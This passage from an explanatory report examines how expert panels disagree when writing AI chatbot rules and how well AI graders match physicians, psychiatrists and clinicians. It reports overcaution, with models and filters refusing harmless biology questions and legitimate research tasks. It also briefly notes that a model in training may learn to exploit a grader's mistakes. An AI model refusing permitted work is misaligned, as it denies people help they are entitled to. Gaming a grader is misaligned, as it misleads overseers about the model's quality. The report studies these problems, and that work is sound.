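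The physicians' marks don't fully support that description. The dispute rates given earlier for 8,526 HealthBench cases, which come from conversations in the consensus set, imply that physicians disagreed in roughly 19% of them. In HealthBench's larger set of physician marks, Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals. Physicians can agree that a chatbot should send emergencies to a hospital but disagree about whether a particular headache is an emergency, or whether "see a doctor soon" is urgent enough.

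Dropping the disputed criteria also doesn't make the training neutral. In the example above, removing the criterion about disclosure would give the warm reply full marks with or without a disclaimer. When two replies score the same, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, so a chatbot that rarely says it is an AI will go on rarely saying so. That would satisfy Rater A but not Rater C. The agreed criteria are a good place to start, but the developer should list the criteria it removed and decide those questions separately.

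### One sentence on disclaimers

A constitution affects training through the person or model that applies its principles, often another AI model. In the method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a principle. An AI model then picks which of two answers better fits the principles, and these choices are used to train a reward model. The arithmetic of split panels also applies here, with an AI model's interpretation replacing the experts' votes.

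Suppose a drafter writes, "Make clear that you are an AI and not a clinician whenever a user might mistake your reply for professional care." All three Stanford psychiatrists could plausibly approve this sentence. The next table shows how people with their views might apply it.

| Situation | Safety-first | Engagement-centered | Culturally informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply to the user in long sleeves, which suggests a counselor | Not needed, because the referral makes it clear | Needed, in a few warm words | Needed |
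| Tenth reply in the same conversation | Not needed | Not needed, because another reminder may end the conversation | Needed |
| The user writes "you're my therapist now" | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The experts would agree on the wording and on the third situation, but disagree on the other two. If the developer only asks them to approve the text, it will report a consensus and leave the disputed cases to the AI model that applies the sentence. The developer could instead ask the panel to apply each draft to a dozen situations and put the settled cases in the specification as examples.

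Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 mostly explains why Claude models should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Reasons help a model handle situations the drafters didn't foresee, but they leave more to interpretation than a rule such as "disclose in the first reply".

### Testing a specification for ambiguity

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such problems in OpenAI's public specification, the Model Spec. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and being honest about business risks. Twelve models answered, five of them from OpenAI. Three other AI models then read the Model Spec and judged whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with it.

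The three judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed 68–77% of the time, for a kappa of 0.42. In one case, a user asked how a bank decides whom to lend to, and the chatbot gave a simplified example for educational purposes. Claude judged the answer compliant, but o3 faulted it for having no disclaimer about not being a licensed financial professional. The two models' verdicts differed in much the same way as the psychiatrists' had, although both models had the full text they were applying.

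Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations, not oversights. Some came from conflicting rules. When someone asks for information that could help either a researcher or an attacker, answering may break the safety rules, while refusing may break the instruction to assume good intentions. The Model Spec was also sometimes too general to separate good answers from merely acceptable ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, every OpenAI model complied with the spec by refusing, but only some suggested safer ways to get protection.

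The method helps drafters find weak passages cheaply. All five OpenAI models broke the specification on 9.7% of the requests where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. But only a panel of experts can find a rule that every model interprets the same way and that half of psychiatrists would reject.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two remedies from American law. The first is to tell the AI model how to interpret rules, as courts follow conventions for interpreting statutes. For the sentence on disclaimers, a drafter might tell the model to follow the rule's purpose when its wording is unclear. The second is to rewrite a rule repeatedly until models apply it more consistently, as an agency issues detailed regulations under a broad law. Both made interpretation more consistent in early tests.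 Models could apply any school's interpretation consistently, however, so experts should check what the rewritten rule requires.

### Five ways to write a rule for a split panel

Once a drafter knows that a split is real, there are five main ways to write the rule.

| Choice | Example | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for everyone | Mention being an AI once, in the first reply to a distressed user | The losing side gives up little, or one mistake could be catastrophic |
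| A rule that depends on context | Mention it again if the user treats the chatbot as a therapist | Experts had different situations in mind, and the chatbot can tell them apart |
| Different rules for different users | Leave it out on a platform for licensed clinicians | Experts agree that an answer suits some people and not others, and the developer can check who is asking |
| A range of acceptable answers | Allow replies with or without it | Each school can accept the other's preferred reply |
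| Referral to a person | Offer to connect the user to a counselor | The case is rare and serious, and someone is available in time |

A rule that depends on context is usually the first option to try, because many disputes come from experts imagining different users. The rule fails if the chatbot cannot detect the condition it depends on, as may happen with the user in long sleeves.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to one target. To keep them all, the developer has to give each one the same reward. With a penalty weight of 0.1, even a 51/49 preference would shift two equally common answers to 60/40, and stronger preferences would nearly eliminate one of them. Equal rewards leave the original model's mix of answers unchanged, so the developer should check that the model doesn't already give one of them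 almost every time.

Referral suits unusual cases, not recurring questions such as the one about disclaimers. If a service has 100,000 conversations a day with distressed users and refers 1% of them, it needs people to handle 1,000 referrals a day.

Some disagreements fit none of the last four choices. If two schools disagree about what the same user is owed in the same situation, and neither can accept the other's reply, the developer has to choose one rule and record the objection.

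### Three levels of access in biology

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models handle biology questions, shows how different rules for different users can work. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. SecureBio, the biosecurity organization behind the test, sorts the prompts into three sets.

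| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance, such as how to get around safety checks on DNA orders | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Research with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as general virus engineering methods | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related biology, including harmless questions close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

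Suppose two virologists disagree about whether a model should answer a question on virus engineering. One wants it to answer because vaccine researchers need the information, and the other wants it to refuse because an attacker could use it. Both may be right about the person they have in mind, so the second level satisfies both without a compromise answer. It doesn't settle whether the question belongs in the first set or the second, which still requires a single rule.

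Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models the way a member of the public would use them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the first two sets, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the prompts in the third set. The strictest models' mistaken refusals clustered around harmless questions near the boundary, where experts are also most likely to disagree.

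The requirement for consensus makes this harder to investigate. The paper's main text doesn't report how often the experts agreed before the reviews, or how many prompts they changed or dropped. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that classifying risks involves subjective judgment and that edge cases may remain. If they published the initial votes, developers could see which prompts the experts had disagreed on and treat a model's errors on those as less serious.

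The middle level is still mostly a proposal. The tests didn't measure whether verified researchers would get answers, and Marshall and colleagues write that nobody has systematically introduced such verification for AI and biosecurity. People can share or fake credentials, institutions supervise their researchers differently, and confirming someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions.

A system also has to recognize which set a request belongs to. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard in attached data. Most of the 16 setups refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones, largely because companies' filters seemed to react to words such as "pathogen". Such filters could block an antivenom project and miss a toxin even if the policy on access were carefully designed.

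Wintermute and colleagues argue that no single pattern of refusals is correct, and that a consumer chatbot shouldn't be held to the same standard as a platform for verified scientists. They label each task by biosafety level, type of biological agent and kind of risk, so that developers can set their own limits. Letting developers do this suits disputes about how much risk to accept for research. It would be less suitable for the psychiatrists' dispute, because they disagree about the same anonymous user, and a person in distress can't be expected to prove who they are before getting a reply.

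### What a specification should record

To judge a rule that "experts reviewed", a reader of a specification needs to know what role the experts had. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority to decide on behalf of others. The role affects how a developer should treat dissent. Removing raters who diverge too far from the designers' judgment is consistent with the first role, but if raters have authority to decide, removing them is closer to discarding votes.

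The specification should describe the panel's role for each contested rule, because a panel can provide evidence about whether disclaimers drive users away and still have no authority over what users are entitled to know. An entry for the rule on disclaimers might look like this, with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Mention being an AI once, in the first reply to a user who shows signs of distress |
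| Panel | Nine psychiatrists from four countries, three from each of three schools; two others declined to take part on principle |
| Role | Evidence about how users react; the company made the final decision |
| Votes before discussion | Five for this rule, three for a reminder in every reply, one for no disclaimer |
| Main objection | Users may forget a single mention in a long conversation |
| Settled examples | Twelve situations, with the panel's verdict on each |
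| Decision | Name of the person responsible, date and reasons |
| Review | After a year, or sooner if a survey finds that more than 5% of users thought they were talking to a clinician |

The votes from before the discussion show how close the decision was, and the review condition gives the company a way to check the main objection. In biosecurity, the settled examples may have to stay private. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says that AI developers and verified researchers have to request access to its prompts. A company could restrict its examples in the same way and still publish who was on the panel, how they voted and who made the decision.

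## Checking AI graders against the panel

Every answer that a model writes in training has to be marked against the rubric, which is far too much work for a panel. If a developer trains on 5,000 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt and 11 criteria per answer, that makes 880,000 marks, more than 14 times as many as HealthBench's 186 physicians produced. Each later pass through the prompts needs another 880,000, because the model's answers change.

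Experts can more easily write the rubrics, which they do only once, but even that is expensive. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) spent about $154,000 on reference answers and rubrics for the 872 Chinese legal questions in *LEXRUBRIC*. Developers therefore usually have the panel mark a small sample, test an AI grader on it, and let the grader mark everything else.

### "As good as the experts"

A common argument for a grader is that it agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. HealthBench tests this with a measure called macro F1. For each verdict ("met" or "not met"):

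F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + false alarms + misses)

For each verdict, a match means that both the grader and a physician gave it, a false alarm means that only the grader did, and a miss means that only the physician did. Macro F1 is the average of the two verdicts' F1 scores, which are calculated from these counts.

Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1, the grader OpenAI used in 2025, had an F1 score of 0.709. A grader that marked criteria as met at random, at the physicians' rate of 77%, would score 0.50. HealthBench's analysis found agreement of 55–75% between physicians, and agreement in the same range between the grader and physicians. Those percentages are probably F1 scores too, since physicians gave the same verdict in 77.5% of cases overall.

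Matching the physicians is a low standard for a grader. Judging from the overall rates, when one physician marked a criterion as not met, a second agreed only about half the time. A grader could do as well as a physician and still miss about half the failures that any one physician would mark. Disagreement among physicians also does not explain all of GPT-4.1's errors. A grader that gave the right verdict whenever the physicians agreed would score at least 0.80, regardless of how it decided the disputed cases.

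Newer results conflict on whether AI graders score higher than physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on the same physician marks and reported a score of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. But *JHealthBench-L* (2026) examined 52 HealthBench cases on which graders scored 0.667–0.674 and physicians scored 0.728.

A grader can also appear to beat experts when researchers compare it with the experts' consensus, which is easier to match than another expert's ratings because it cancels some individual errors. In VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, GPT-4o reached an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, while the clinicians reached 0.77 with each other. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, so the grader was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with each other. Three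 newer models did about as well as GPT-4o against the consensus, with alphas of 0.77 to 0.82.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison fairer by holding out each human rater in turn and comparing their ratings with the median of the others. It used three sets of ratings of code and software documentation. The best AI graders from the original studies all scored below the held-out humans overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better than those graders.

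Some acceptance rules are even easier to pass. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts a grader if its F1 is at least the lower quartile of three physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. A smaller test gives a wider interval, so a grader can meet the second condition because the researchers collected too little data.

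### Right order, wrong level

An AI grader may rank answers much as experts do and still misjudge how safe they are. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found correlations between graders' and experts' scores of 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. Correlation doesn't show whether a grader scores every answer higher or lower than experts do by the same amount.

The chemical and biological safety study shows how far the scores of an AI grader, in this case the cheap 2024 model GPT-4o-mini, can differ from those of experts. Jin and colleagues found that the grader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the experts' average for how well models kept to their limits, and 0.63 for how useful their answers would be to an attacker. But the grader scored 23.8 points out of 100 higher than the experts on the first scale, which made models look safer, and 18.4 points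 higher on the second, which made their answers look more dangerous.

On the first scale, the grader scored conversations it labeled safe about 17 points too high and those it labeled unsafe 40 points too high, so subtracting 23.8 points from every score wouldn't correct the scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use it only to compare models.

In CounselBench, Li and colleagues had AI models rate the same counseling answers as their 100 professionals. Most graders gave higher scores than the professionals did, and all gave every answer the lowest possible toxicity score, even answers that professionals had flagged. Most found none of the toxic or incorrect sentences that at least two professionals had marked. Most of these graders are now old, but they included GPT-5, which came closest to the professionals' ranking of the answers' sources. The professionals scored Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4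 almost equally, with averages of 3.26 and 3.28, so it means little that the graders reversed their order, although Li and colleagues stress this.

Other graders are too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the main grader called 44% of 120 medical answers unsafe, compared with 6.7% for the majority of clinicians. It caught every answer the clinicians rejected, but about 45 of its 53 warnings were false. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), graders scored clinical safety 0.95 points lower than clinicians did, and the paper calls this direction of error desirable. Such strictness is reasonable for a first screening before people look at the answers. But a chatbot trained to satisfy such a grader would learn to avoid many good answers, including some that would have led a distressed user to seek help.

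Graders can also agree well with human raters on one criterion and poorly on another. Reese and colleagues compared the majority vote of three graders with human ratings of replies to users with psychosis. Kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends testing a grader on each criterion separately.

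### Four graders and two clinicians

The study of medical answers with missing information tested more recent graders. Afrasyab had four AI models answer 50 conversations whose last message broke off halfway, then had each model grade all 200 answers. An answer passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. Without seeing the graders' verdicts, the two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70% of a sample of 50 answers (kappa 0.47).

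| Grader | Answers approved | Gap from stricter clinician | Gap from more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 | +10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 | +2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 | −4 |

All four graders were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. How lenient a grader looks therefore depends on which clinician the developer hired. Afrasyab suggests that both clinicians may have defensible policies, where one requires clarification before advice and the other accepts conditional advice that admits uncertainty.

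The choice of grader also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other three graders approved 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only grader, but third when all four graders were used. GPT-5.5 was lenient toward every model, which explains part of the gap in approval rates. The remaining 10 points or so could be due to chance, since there were only 50 answers. Using a grader from a different company is still an easy precaution.

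### Why agreement among graders isn't enough

Agreement among graders shows that they apply a similar standard, but that standard can still be wrong, just as four thermometers can agree when they all read two degrees too high. Graders that learned from similar text may miss the same problems.

Afrasyab's graders agreed with each other (kappa 0.65) more than the two clinicians did. All four graders approved 31 of the 50 answers that the clinicians judged, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of those 31 and the more lenient one rejected five. The graders were also unanimous most often where they differed most from people. When a prompt lacked necessary information, they were unanimous on 88% of answers, but their approval rate was 27 points above the human majority's. For administrative tasks such as rewriting a text, they were unanimous on only 56%, and the gap was 3 points. These groups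 are small, and Afrasyab, who sorted the prompts, was also one of the three people whose votes determined the human majority.

Adding graders doesn't guarantee better judgments. In the psychosis study, the three graders together reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human raters, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone reached 0.75. Requiring all four of Afrasyab's graders to approve an answer gave a kappa of 0.56 with the stricter clinician, compared with 0.30 when two approvals were enough. With the more lenient clinician, the two rules gave similar kappas (0.38 and 0.35). The stricter rule is better only if the developer wants the stricter clinician's standard.

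Legal graders show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues ranked 18 models with four graders, and the rankings were almost identical, correlating at 0.996 or higher with the main grader's. The main grader's correlation with three legal experts was lower, at 0.886. However, the experts ranked only six models, and the full set included some very weak ones that any grader would put last.

### How a minority school disappears

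Suppose ten psychiatrists judge 100 replies, of which 20 are dangerous, 50 are harmless but have no disclaimer, and 30 are harmless and have one. All ten reject the dangerous replies. Seven accept all 80 harmless replies, while the other three share Rater C's standard and reject the 50 without a disclaimer. The developer keeps only the majority verdict on each reply and trains a grader that reproduces those verdicts perfectly.

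| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grader and majority verdict | 100% |
| Grader and each of the seven | 100% |
| Grader and each of the three | 50% |
| Grader and a psychiatrist, on average | 85% |
| Two psychiatrists, on average | 77% |

The developer can truthfully report that the grader agrees with psychiatrists more often than they agree with each other. A grader that applied the three dissenters' standard would agree with the average psychiatrist only 65% of the time, so it would fail the same test. Holding out one psychiatrist at a time doesn't reveal the problem either. On average, a held-out psychiatrist matches the majority of the other nine on 85% of replies, while the grader matches that majority on every reply.

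This grader rewards harmless replies equally with or without a disclaimer, so training does not change how the chatbot uses disclaimers. The three psychiatrists' standard therefore has no effect on training, even though nobody at the company decided to make disclaimers optional.

Developers who prompt an existing model instead of training a grader get the same result if they keep the instructions that best match the majority. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines this problem for tasks in which several ratings may be correct, and finds that the way researchers collect ratings can distort the test of a grader. One remedy is to let experts mark every verdict they consider defensible, so that a grader loses credit only for verdicts they did not mark.

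### Checks on a grader

The most important check is to compare the grader with each school separately, criterion by criterion. In the example above, this would show 100% agreement with one school and 50% with the other. If the developer has deliberately chosen the majority's rule on disclaimers, the 50% is expected. If it hasn't, it should decide on a rule before training starts, or use a separate grader for each school.

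The developer should also test the grader on experts who had no part in writing the rubric or adjusting the grader's instructions. Otherwise the test may only show that the grader matches the judging habits of the people who built it. The developer should score the grader and each held-out expert against the same target, such as the verdicts of the remaining experts from one school.

The test needs enough dangerous answers to show how many the grader misses. In VERA-MH, the four graders missed 15–23% of the ratings that clinicians had agreed were "high potential for harm", which the overall alpha doesn't show. If 6.7% of answers are unsafe, a random sample would need about 1,500 answers to include 100 unsafe ones. The developer can reach that number with fewer answers by oversampling risky prompts, as *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency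 prompting* did in a further test. The developer should not use the grader's own warnings to choose the answers, because the test would then leave out the dangerous answers the grader misses.

A grader that passes on one model's answers can be less accurate on another's. As a grader, GPT-4o had an alpha of 0.92 with the clinicians' consensus on conversations with GPT-4o itself, but 0.71 on those with Gemini 3, a newer model. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations, but their confidence intervals don't overlap. The developer should repeat the test for every new model, and also during training, since a model may learn to write answers that exploit the grader's mistakes. If the developer replaces the grader, the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. *MeditronFO* found that, compared with OpenAI's grader, its own scored one model 6.4 points lower on HealthBench's consensus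 criteria but higher on the full test, so no single correction would make the two sets of scores comparable.

Finally, people should review answers on which the graders disagree. Afrasyab's four graders split on 13 of the 50 answers that the clinicians judged. At that rate, 80,000 training answers would produce about 21,000 disagreements, so a panel could review only a sample, starting with the most common kinds of disagreement. The panel should also review some answers that every grader approved, with experts from each school judging them before seeing the graders' verdicts.
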